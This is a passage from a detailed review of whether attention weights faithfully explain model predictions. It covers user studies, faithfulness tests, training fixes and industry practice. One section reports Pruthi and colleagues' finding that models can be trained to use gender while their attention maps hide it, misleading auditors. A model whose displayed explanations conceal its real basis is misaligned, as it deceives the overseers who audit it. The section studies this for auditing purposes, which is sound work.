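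They describe this as worse than random because they expect random weights to score 50 percent. But that figure is right only if the weights are spread evenly. Suppose a map puts 80 percent of its weight on 4 of 30 words, and the influential word is equally likely to be any of the 30. The words ranked above it would then hold at least 69 percent of the weight on average. The result shows the weights were a poor guide, but they may have been no worse than chance.

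On a second dataset, about whether one party helps or harms another, the same training method improved both plausibility and faithfulness. The table shows the average position of two words in the attention ranking, where 1 is the top:

| Training | Human rationale | Most influential word, for correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.00 | 8.46 |
| With 100 rationales | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| With all rationales | 1.55 | 2.02 |

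Zhong and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the annotations. Rationales in the second dataset average fewer than two words, while those in the first average more than four and include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". No one could have learned from the workers' approval that the weights were unfaithful on the first dataset. The workers saw only sentences that both versions had classified correctly, so the study does not show how they would have judged a map for a wrong prediction.

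### What the physician's ratings measured

The physician who rated explanations for CAML, the medical coding model, compared four methods without knowing which was which. For each of 100 predicted codes, Mullenbach and colleagues showed the four words that each method ranked highest, with five words of context on either side. One method used no prediction model and instead searched the discharge summary for the words most similar to the code's official description.

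| Source of the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Text matching did as well as attention, although it cannot explain a prediction because it does not use the model. The comparison slightly favoured text matching, since Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where it found no similar words, about 12 percent of all pairs of summaries and codes. A difference of two codes in 100, judged by one physician, is too small to show which method is better.

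Word matching can also fail in obvious ways. For a code for systolic heart failure, it selected a passage that included the phrase "systolic pressure is normal", while CAML selected one about a leaking heart valve. The physician marked neither as informative, but marked the logistic regression passage, which mentioned "systolic dysfunction", as highly informative.

The ratings measure plausibility, so they are not evidence that CAML used the highlighted passages. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), a later study of the same task, nevertheless describes a variant of CAML as one that "seeks to produce its own faithful explanations".

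### The effect of colours and bars

Ratings also depend on how designers display the weights. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a type and gave its probability. In some conditions, a browser extension also displayed the model's attention weights on the words of the abstract. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the probability and the highlighted words were, from 1 to 5.

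The probability scored above 4 on average for every type of article. The highlights scored much lower, and their score depended on the display. For systematic reviews, they averaged 2.58 when the weights appeared as background shading and 1.75 as a bar under each word. The experts liked the bars least, although design theory would favour them because people compare lengths more accurately than shades.

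Every display showed weights from the same model, so a company could improve its ratings by replacing bars with shading, without telling users anything more about the model. The exact averages come from only five experts and may not hold for other users, but the low scores are a reason not to assume that doctors want these highlights.

Carvallo and colleagues measured the experts' opinions and perceived workload, but did not report whether the highlights helped them classify articles more accurately. The model was very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.97, so the experts had good reason to value its predicted probability more than the words it highlighted.

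### Comparing attention with human reasons

Researchers can also compare attention weights with the words people mark in the text, instead of asking people for their opinions. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2021) does this for a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using an LSTM for each sentence and attention between them. The human markings come from e-SNLI, whose annotators marked about 18 percent of the words.

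The attention weights matched these rationales only loosely, because much of the weight fell on articles, punctuation and other words that people rarely marked. A simple rule matched the human marks better, with a correlation of 0.52. It scores each word by how close its meaning is to the words in the other sentence. Part of its advantage came from ignoring common grammatical words, since nouns, verbs and adjectives make up almost three quarters or more of what the annotators marked. Nguyen and colleagues also tested only pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, where similar words are a natural clue.

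Attention weights can be faithful even when they match human reasons poorly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that words about animals and the outdoors are especially common in the sentence pairs they tested, so a model could use those words as a shortcut. A faithful map would then highlight "dog" or "outside", which would lower its agreement with human rationales. Consistent with this, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with the rationales in experiments on the same dataset.

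The model's design may also explain the mismatch. Its classifier receives the LSTM's summary of each sentence as well as the attention-weighted sum. If the summaries are enough to give the right answer, training does little to make the attention layer focus on the important words.

*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) uses eye tracking to compare a sentiment classifier's attention with the words that readers looked at. With a window of four words, the two shared about 50 percent of their words on one collection of texts and about 40 percent on another. Attention overlapped more with the readers' gaze than with random values.

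*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions. Among LSTMs and convolutional networks, models whose attention was more similar to human gaze performed better. This did not hold for XLNet, a transformer, which performed best overall. Similarity to human reading is therefore a poor way to choose between such models. It is an even weaker test of an explanation, because people look at many words that do not affect their answer.

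### Predicting whether a model is right

A user who can tell when a model is likely to be wrong can ignore it in those cases. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, tested whether attention maps help people tell. Their transformer answers questions about photographs. One group of people saw a photograph and a question and judged whether the model would answer correctly. Another group also saw an attention map. Both groups could earn a bonus for accuracy.

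People correctly predicted whether the model would answer correctly 57.18 percent of the time without the attention map and 56.87 percent with it; guessing would give about 50 percent. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture, but the maps were almost equally relevant when the model was wrong. The average rank correlation between the attention maps and maps of where people had looked was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones.

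In one example, a model is shown a photograph of a dump truck and asked what kind of truck it is. The attention map highlights the truck, but the model answers "pickup". The map marks the right object but doesn't show whether the model has recognised it.

Ray and colleagues then trained another network to predict where the model is likely to make mistakes, and added maps that highlight those regions. With both kinds of map and a better choice of attention heads, people's accuracy improved by about 30 percent. The improvement depended on information about likely errors that the original attention maps did not provide.

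### Detecting fake hotel reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, compared attention with other explanations on a task that people find hard, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Guests wrote half of the reviews in the dataset, and people paid to imagine a stay wrote the other half. In one experiment, 480 people recruited online each judged 20 reviews, with ten words highlighted in each. The highlights came from the coefficients of a linear classifier, from LIME applied to BERT, or from BERT's attention weights.

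People judged the reviews most accurately with the linear classifier's highlights and least accurately with BERT's attention highlights, even though BERT itself was more accurate than the linear classifier (90.9 percent compared with 86.3 percent).

The comparison does not isolate the choice of words, however, because the highlights also differed in colour. The linear classifier and LIME have signed scores, so their highlights were red for words that suggest a fake review and green for words that suggest a genuine one. Attention has no sign, and its highlights were all blue. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues gave people a short tutorial and then showed them the linear classifier's words in a single colour. These highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over the tutorial alone, whereas red and green highlights raised it from about 60 to about 70 percent. Attention may therefore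 have done badly mainly because it lacks a sign. Showing LIME's words in blue as well would have tested this.

People can also infer the classifier's answer from the red and green colouring. If most of the dark words are red, the classifier probably classified the review as fake. Telling people the answer outright brought no significant further improvement, perhaps because they had already worked it out from the colours. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from following the classifier's answer rather than understanding the reasons for it.

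Even accurate highlights can be hard to understand. For example, the word "Chicago" counted as a sign of a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than specific places. In interviews, all 12 participants who had studied example reviews were confused about why certain words were highlighted. One said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason" for the highlights.

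### Random highlights also increase trust

An earlier study of the same task, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), appeared at FAT* in 2019. Pruthi and colleagues list it among works that claim attention helps interpret predictions, but its highlights came from the coefficients of a linear classifier, so it provides no direct evidence about attention. It does show how highlighted words can affect people's trust, which is relevant to any heat map.

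Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of cases in which people followed the classifier's prediction. People followed the prediction 78.7 percent of the time when they saw a heat map of the classifier's most important words, and 73.4 percent of the time when they saw a heat map of random words. Even with random words, they followed the prediction significantly more often than when they saw it without a heat map.

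Lai and Tan found that the real heat map made people follow the classifier more often, which made them more accurate because the classifier was right 87 percent of the time. People were 61.9 percent accurate with the prediction alone and 72.5 percent accurate with the real heat map added. But with the real heat map, they did not follow correct predictions significantly more often than incorrect ones, so there was no clear evidence that it helped them notice the classifier's mistakes.

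If random highlights can increase trust, an attention map could do the same even when its weights have little to do with the prediction. A company that tests its heat maps on users should include random ones for comparison and check how often people follow the model when it is wrong.

### Judging whether a model used gender

Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to rely on gender while its attention maps show little weight on gender words. They then studied whether such maps mislead people. The models classified biographies from *Bias in Bios* as those of surgeons or other physicians. In the biographies used, gender was a strong clue to occupation.

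Three graduate students unfamiliar with the research looked at 50 biographies for each of three models, with words highlighted by attention weight. For each biography, they said whether they suspected gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The third model was an adversary of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained.

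| Model | Predictions that seemed influenced by gender | Average trust in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Altered to hide its use of gender | 0% | 2.67 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models were about 96 percent accurate and used gender information to reach that level. A similar model that Pruthi and colleagues trained without gender words reached 93.3 percent.

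Three students are too few to estimate how often professional auditors would be misled. The trust scores are especially fragile because each student rated each model only once. The averages of 3.00 and 2.67 correspond to totals of nine and eight points, so one point from one student accounts for the whole difference.

The drop from 66 percent to zero is much stronger evidence. It rests on 150 answers per model, and the students agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement. The result is also easy to understand from the instructions, which described the highlights as marking words thought to be responsible for the prediction. The negative answer read "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction". A student or regulator who accepts that description and sees no gender words highlighted has little reason to choose a different answer.

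The 66 percent figure does not show that the students judged the ordinary model correctly, because Pruthi and colleagues did not report which predictions would have changed if the person's gender words had been different. The students may have suspected that gender influenced a prediction whenever a word such as "Ms." was highlighted, even if the word had not changed the outcome.

They gave the lowest possible trust score to the adversary's highlights, which failed to show its gender bias. Even so, they reported no suspicion of gender bias in any of its predictions.

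For an audit, the fact that the deception worked at all matters more than the small sample. A company that knows a regulator will inspect its attention maps has the opportunity and motive to produce reassuring ones. The regulator can instead run a swap test on the gender words, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did.

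## How researchers responded after 2019

Some researchers responded to the critique by changing how they train models, so that attention weights would better indicate importance. Others turned to feature attribution or built models designed to support a different kind of explanation. Several papers from 2026 still treat a large share of attention as evidence of what a model relied on.

### Making hidden states differ

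The first repairs started from a diagnosis of the LSTM. If its hidden states are all alike, any weighted sum of them is nearly the same, and the weights hardly matter. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity with a quantity called conicity:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average of the $n$ hidden states. Conicity is 1 if the states all point in the same direction, and about 0.71 for two of equal length at right angles.

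*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, describes two modified LSTMs that researchers built. The Diversity LSTM adds a penalty for high conicity to the training objective. The Orthogonal LSTM uses the Gram–Schmidt process to remove the part of each new vector that points in the same direction as earlier ones. Both had much lower conicity than an ordinary LSTM. Relative to the ordinary model, the Diversity LSTM's accuracy ranged from 7.7 percent lower to 6.7 percent higher. At the lower end, a classifier with 80 percent accuracy would drop to about 74 percent, which is a large loss to accept for a clearer heat map.

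The modified models also produced more plausible attention maps. The ordinary LSTM placed a significant amount of attention on punctuation in several datasets, as Bibal and colleagues note in their review of the debate. The Diversity LSTM highlighted shorter and more focused rationales.

Making the hidden states differ from one another gives the attention weights more influence on the output, but it does not limit each state to information about its own word. The state at "film" could differ greatly from the neighbouring states and still encode that the film is dull.

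### Tying each hidden state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder addressed this second problem. A classifier has no incentive to remember individual words once it has worked out the answer, so they gave it one. Their simplest effective method adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ that represents the word before the LSTM processes it:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

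$T$ is the number of words, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version hides some of the words during training and makes the LSTM predict both those words and the class.

They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained models, as Jain and Wallace had done. The table shows F1 scores in percent and the number of points lost after shuffling:

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Loss after shuffling | LSTM with distance penalty | Loss after shuffling |
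|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

The penalty cost at most 1.2 points of F1 and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. Tutek and Šnajder also showed why. Because the weights sum to 1 and the final layer is linear, the classifier's score can be written as

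$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,(W h_i + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ belong to the final layer. Each bracket is the score the model would give if all the attention were on word $i$. For correctly classified texts from AG News, these single-word scores corresponded to an average probability of 0.887 in the ordinary LSTM and 0.615 with the penalty, where 0.5 would be neutral. In the ordinary model, most hidden states already contained the answer, so it made little difference which of them had the most weight. This is direct evidence for an explanation that had been a conjecture in 2019.

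The remedy was less consistent in other settings. With dot-product attention, predicting hidden words made the IMDB model slightly less sensitive to shuffling, with a loss of 18.5 points compared with 22.9 for the ordinary model. In preliminary tests with three LSTM layers instead of one, the model with the distance penalty lost only 21.3 points on IMDB.

Attention can be faithful only if the model depends on its attention weights, but this dependence is not sufficient, because a heavily weighted state may still carry information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder did not test for this by deleting words from the input. They also defined a faithful map as one that puts most of its weight on the words a human reader would consider relevant to the decision, which is a definition of plausibility. They did not claim to have solved the problem, and they warned that a single bad explanation could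 have consequences where people act on it.

### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, did delete words from the input. They left the hidden states as they were and multiplied each one by an extra number:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

The model learns one value, $s_i$, for each word in its vocabulary and uses it wherever the word appears, like a coefficient in a bag-of-words model. The researchers tested the method on five datasets with five kinds of network, including LSTMs and BERT, and predictive performance stayed about the same.

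They ranked words by attention weight, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. One test deleted the top word and counted how often the predicted class changed. The other kept deleting words until it changed. These are the average results for dot-product attention with the simplest version of the word scores:

| Ranking | Class changed by deleting the top word, without → with word scores | Share of words deleted before the class changed, without → with word scores |
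|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.4% → 4.3% | 60% → 52% |
| Gradient | 6.9% → 10.9% | 42% → 22% |
| Weight × gradient | 8.2% → 11.8% | 41% → 21% |

Almost all the improvement was in the two rankings that use gradients. The attention weight alone became less reliable for identifying the most important word, which is the word readers notice first on a heat map.

A possible reason is that a hidden state's coefficient in the sum is now $\alpha_i s_i$, but a heat map of attention shows only $\alpha_i$. If two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and scores of 0.2 and 2, their coefficients are 0.12 and 0.6, so the map would highlight the word with the smaller coefficient. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ does not have this problem because it includes $s_i$.

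The difference is large in long documents. The hospital records in the study averaged 2,180 words. With word scores, deleting words in order of weight times gradient changed the predicted type of anaemia after an average of 44 deletions, down from 220 without them. Deleting words in order of attention weight took more than 500 deletions, or about 24 percent of the words.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that, in 40 of 50 comparisons, their best ranking beat three methods that do not use attention. However, they applied those methods to models without word scores. Part of the advantage may come from the model rather than the explanation, since word scores also improved the other methods in most cases.

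### Sparser maps and more plausible maps

An attention map that highlights a few words is easier to read than one that spreads weight over many, so some researchers trained models to concentrate their attention. According to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that making attention weights sparser generally reduced their agreement with other explanation methods. Agreement between methods is a weak test of faithfulness, as Neely and colleagues argued, but the result does not support the common assumption that a sparser map is a better explanation.

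Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared sparsity with two other kinds of training. They used LSTMs and three datasets with human rationales: e-SNLI, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. In each case they added a term to the training objective:

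- Regularisation rewards concentrated weights.
- Supervision rewards agreement with the human rationales.
- Semi-supervision rewards agreement with an automatic map that highlights mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Regularisation and supervision brought the attention maps closer to the human rationales on all three datasets, while semi-supervision had little effect on the hate-speech data. When regularisation was too strong, the F-score on e-SNLI fell from 0.815 to about 0.793, and the attention for one pair of sentences about children on a rug ended up on "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second.

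On the Yelp reviews, semi-supervision produced more plausible maps than supervision did, and their score approached the automatic map's. A developer could have achieved the same plausibility by displaying the automatic map, which contains no information about the model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so their results do not show whether the trained maps were better evidence of what the classifier used. Zhong and colleagues' mixed results with human rationales are a reason not to assume an improvement.

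The model's depth mattered more than any of the three methods. Nguyen and colleagues found that the maps became less plausible with all three methods as the number of LSTM layers rose from one to three to five. Their preliminary experiments with models like BERT gave them little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible weights. Most of the fixes therefore apply to a type of model that was already going out of use when researchers proposed them.

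### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova thought these efforts were misdirected. They pointed out that the intended user was often a developer who wanted to know which input words were important. Gradient and erasure methods exist for that purpose, and they saw "no compelling reasons" to use attention instead. They considered it a coincidence that attention supplies one number per word. They asked authors to state whom an explanation is for and what it should achieve.

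According to Bibal and colleagues, Thorne and colleagues (2019) had already applied LIME to a network with attention and obtained good explanations that the attention weights could not provide.

Nguyen and colleagues defend attention by arguing that other methods need extra computation for every prediction, and that these methods benefit only developers because nobody can train them to look plausible to ordinary users. The first argument is weak for gradients, which take little more computation than attention. The second is a reason for caution, since an attention map that a developer can train to look convincing is poor evidence in an audit.

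Experimental results are a better defence of attention. Attention did better than gradients on short film reviews in Basu and Chakraborty's tests, and Edin and colleagues got their best results by multiplying attention by gradients. Bastings and Filippova were right that attention has no special status as an explanation, but it can still be a useful part of one.

Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who had been on opposing sides in 2019, also built an alternative together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) presents a system that selects the explanation before it makes the prediction. As Jain and Wiegreffe describe it, the system keeps only the words whose attention scores exceed a threshold, then classifies the text from those words.

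The classifier never sees the other words, a guarantee that an ordinary heat map lacks. If the selected words are "dull" and "slow", "superb" cannot have contributed directly to that classification. But it may have influenced the selection, because the selecting model reads the whole text. A system could remove "she" from a biography and still select different words for women than for men. Nguyen and colleagues note that systems of this general type trade accuracy for shorter selections because the classifier loses access to the full context.

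### Training a language model for explanation

Madsen and colleagues treat the dispute over attention as part of a wider conflict between two schools. The intrinsic school holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the post-hoc school holds that researchers can explain any model after training, even if doing so is difficult. Madsen and colleagues count attention in the older recurrent models as intrinsic because the weights were part of the design. They argue that neither school has reliably produced faithful explanations.

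They propose three other directions: designing models whose explanations are easy to test, training models so that their explanations become faithful, and having models produce an explanation along with each prediction. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs pursued the first two with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Although the model is a transformer, its explanations do not use attention weights.

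Its input explanation is an erasure test. The score of token $i$ is the drop in the model's score for an output token $y$ when a mask token replaces token $i$:

$$r_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Hase and colleagues had shown that such a test can mislead if the model was not trained on masked text. Steerling-8B does not have this problem, because its main training task is to reconstruct text with a random share of its tokens masked.

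The model also explains its outputs by concept. Guide Labs compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or a formal tone, and labelled training texts with them. A layer near the end of the network represents these concepts, and the output score is exactly the sum of their contributions $\phi_k$ and a remainder $\rho$:

$$\ell_y = \sum_k \phi_k(y) + \rho(y)$$

If a word has a score of 6, the model might attribute 3.5 to one concept, 1.5 to another and 1 to the remainder. A large remainder means that the named concepts account for little of the output. An attention map cannot show that something is missing, because its weights always add up to 1.

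Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. In smaller models trained for comparison, the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with the amount of computation. These results are good evidence that language models can be explainable without being weak.

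The explanations have limits that an auditor would need to know. Masking one token at a time misses cases in which either of two words would have been enough on its own. A concept's label may also be incomplete, as in Guide Labs' example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score would be numerically correct, but an auditor who searched the list of concepts for gender would not find it. Unlike gradients, the method cannot explain a model that a company already uses, because it depends on how the model was trained.

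### A scattered debate

Knowledge of the critique spread unevenly, even among researchers who studied attention. In a 2022 review, Bibal and colleagues found a "lack of communication" between the areas involved. Theorists, designers of new models and researchers who ran studies with people mostly did not refer to work outside their own area, and sometimes not even to work within it. Surveys that mentioned the debate usually did so briefly.

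Of the 28 works in the review's summary, nine examined a transformer, and few of these dealt with the problem of having many attention heads. Three years after the dispute began, researchers therefore still had much more evidence about recurrent classifiers than about the transformers that were replacing them.

The review also distinguishes between explaining why a model made a particular prediction, which is what a patient or a rejected applicant wants to know, and explaining how the model works in general. Attention has been more useful for the second. Bibal and colleagues cite a study of BERT by Clark and colleagues (2019), in which some attention heads specialised in grammatical relations, such as linking a verb to its direct object. This finding helps researchers understand the model, but it does not tell an applicant which words in an application led to its rejection.

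Jain and Wiegreffe made a similar distinction when they looked back on the dispute in December 2023. They agreed that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that researchers must test faithfulness and plausibility separately. They considered attention "no longer very useful" for explaining single outputs in the broader tasks that people now give language models. They also saw the number of weights in a large transformer as a challenge.

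Some researchers still thought attention was important to understand because it is one of the mechanisms by which transformers copy text and retrieve facts. They also advised caution with analogies between machines and human behaviour, because attention is easy to compute and its maps are "cognitively satisfying".

### Attention shares as evidence in 2026

Researchers still use attention to draw conclusions about single outputs. Three papers from 2026 show how they do this with current models and how much difference a check can make, though they cannot show how common the practice is.

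*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that process images and text reason faithfully about images. The models had to find the differences between nearly identical photographs, in 3,000 pairs. Some contradicted themselves, for instance by answering yes both when asked if two pictures were the same and when asked if they were different. The researchers attribute part of this failure to "decaying visual attention", a fall in the share of attention on the image as the model wrote out its reasoning.

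Some decline in attention to the images is automatic as the model writes more tokens. If 500 of 1,000 tokens represent the images and every token has the same attention score, the images receive half the attention. After the model has written another 500 tokens, their share is a third, although no score has changed. To show that a model is relying less on the images, researchers would have to compare the decline with this baseline, or restore the attention and see whether the answers improve. Lv and colleagues developed a method that recalibrates the model's use of visual evidence, and they report more faithful reasoning. But the method also aims to align the reasoning with what the model perceives, so an improvement would not by itself show that declining attention had caused the errors.

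They interpret a second type of failure in the same way. Sometimes the attention map highlighted the right object but the model described it wrongly. They take this to mean that the model overrode the evidence it was attending to, but it may have failed to recognise the object, like the model that attended to a dump truck and answered "pickup".

Le, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*, go further and define faithfulness as a share of attention. Their recommender system predicts how many stars a user will give a book, a piece of music or a business. It first writes an analysis of the user, an analysis of the item and a judgement of how well they match, and then outputs the rating. To shorten this reasoning, they merge the model with a faster one that gives ratings directly. They want to protect the attention heads that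 connect the rating to the reasoning, so they give each head a score for "decision faithfulness":

$$\text{faith} = \frac{m_{\text{match}}}{m_{\text{match}} + m_{\text{analyses}} + m_{\text{prompt}}}$$

Each $m$ is the head's attention from the rating to one part of the preceding text. A head with attention weights of 0.45 on the match judgement, 0.15 on the analyses and 0.30 on the prompt has a score of 0.5.

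Le and colleagues do not cite the critique of attention, but they ran two relevant checks. In the first, which does not use attention weights, they replaced parts of the reasoning with filler text. Replacing the match judgement changed the predicted ratings 3.3 to 5.1 times as much as replacing either analysis, which is good evidence that the rating depends on that judgement.

In the second check, they disabled the 5 percent of heads with the highest faithfulness scores. This changed the model's output 4.2 to 5.6 times as much as disabling random heads, so the score does identify important heads. But disabling a head removes all of its effects, so the check does not show that these heads are important because they attend to the match judgement. Blocking only their attention to that passage would test this more directly.

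The score also contributed little to the final system. When Le and colleagues left it out, the average error in the predicted rating rose from 0.5348 to 0.5350 stars for music and fell from 0.7564 to 0.7544 for Yelp businesses. The reasoning became slightly longer for both. An engineer can use such a score as a rough guide without much risk, because any harm would show up in the finished system's accuracy. The name "decision faithfulness" is the greater problem, because someone reading a report on a recommender may take it to mean that the system's stated reasons have been tested against its real ones.

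The clearest check is in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026). Ten language models were given statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believes X. The right answer is always yes, but the models often said no when X was false, apparently because they were judging whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it. For false claims, all ten models put a larger share of attention on the claim when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. The difference was statistically significant in nine models, both before and after controlling for the length of the claim.

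They do not cite the critique either, but they then tested whether the extra attention caused the errors. While a model wrote its answer, they subtracted a constant from its attention scores for the claim, choosing the size of the constant that worked best on 50 separate questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 73.9 to 82.4 percent. Its ability to judge whether the same claims were true fell by only about one percentage point, so the model had not simply become more inclined to say yes. In eight of the other nine models, accuracy changed by about one point or less, and in the smallest Llama model it fell by 2.4 points.

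Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had the largest relative difference in attention to the claim, averaging 7.1 percent for wrong answers and 3.8 percent for right ones. Reducing that attention barely changed its accuracy, which went from 64.7 to 64.4 percent, even though the attention shares alone would have made this model look like the best candidate for the intervention. The result does not prove that the claim had no influence, because other tokens in the prompt already contained information from it before the model began its answer.

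A plain instruction worked much better. When Nguyen and Salim told the models that their job was not to check facts, average accuracy across all ten models rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent on false claims introduced by phrases such as "I believe" and "I think".

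## What practitioners use: interviews, surveys and software

Companies that explain their models mostly use feature attribution, especially SHAP, and interviewers have found very little use of attention weights. This was true both within a year of Jain and Wallace's paper and about five years later. Nobody measured practice before 2019, so companies may have stopped using attention weights or may never have started.

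### Shapley values for loans, gradients for text

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (FAT* 2020). About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other 30 or so came from about 20 organisations and described how those organisations used such methods. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and about half were academic or non-profit. These organisations were probably more interested in explanations than the average company.

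Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use:

| Field | What the model does | Technique | Who uses the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Assesses risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
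| Content moderation | Finds malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Distributes cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Classifies sentiment | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Healthcare | Checks access to Medicare | Smallest change that alters the decision | Engineers |
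| Content moderation | Detects objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers |

None of the eight entries names attention. "Feature attribution" could include attention maps, but the descriptions of individual companies are more specific. One company, which works with financial institutions, used Shapley values for credit models. For text, it used Integrated Gradients to show content moderators which word contributed most to a review being flagged as malicious. Another company ranked the words of a post by gradient, then altered the top-ranked words to see how few changes would flip the sentiment label. Applied papers had proposed attention for this kind of task.

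A third company made gradient-based heat maps of drivers' faces. Its engineers discovered that a model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The maps helped them review individual videos, but they found no useful way to combine maps from 100 million frames. Attention maps of images would have the same problem, since an average over many images is of little use when the faces are in different places.

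In five of the eight examples, the explanations were for engineers. The company working on credit models could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Loan officers could see these explanations but applicants could not, although the company hoped to change that.

The company also asked risk analysts to check, before launch, that a model used the same features a person would. It preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations often did not match human intuition. Both are tests of plausibility. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the ground truth for explanations. Only one of the eight examples, smile detection, involved comparing explanation methods by their faithfulness. The companies therefore used different explanation methods from the applied papers on attention, but often judged them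 in the same way.

The study appeared in January 2020, eleven months after *Attention is not Explanation*. Companies need time to choose a method and build it into a product, so these results provide little evidence about the critique's effect.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. Many had experimented with LIME and SHAP and were uneasy about them, mostly because the results were unstable and the methods were opaque. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because it gave very different results on each run. SHAP was consistent, but the same person added, "I'm not saying that's good enough."

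Practitioners also used explanations to win the trust of colleagues, auditors and clients. One who worked on healthcare models said doctors named five things they always look at, and the model's display then had to include them. Such a display may help a doctor decide, but it would leave out a sixth factor even if that factor had determined the prediction.

### What industry tutorials taught

Companies also taught explanation methods to researchers. Gade, Geyik and colleagues from LinkedIn, Amazon and Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation software, presented a tutorial at FAT* in January 2020. All five presenters also took part in a tutorial the following month at AAAI, a general AI conference. The AAAI slides, *Explainable AI in Industry* (Lecue, Gade and colleagues, 2020), give "Attribute a text sentiment network's prediction to individual words" as an example of attribution.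 They list three kinds of attribution method: deleting features, gradients, and passing the score back through the network's layers. Shapley values and LIME follow. Attention is not on the list, which the slides describe as incomplete.

The case studies show what the presenters' companies used. Fiddler's software explained single predictions with Shapley values, for instance to tell a bank's customer-support staff why the bank had rejected a loan. An airline project used an LSTM to predict flight delays. Researchers had built many attention-based explanations on LSTMs, but this project explained a delay by comparing it with past cases.

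LinkedIn used Integrated Gradients to explain how a neural network ranked candidates for recruiters. The method compares an input $x$ with a baseline $b$. It moves from $b$ to $x$ in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the model's score and $\text{IG}_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores, $F(x) - F(b)$.

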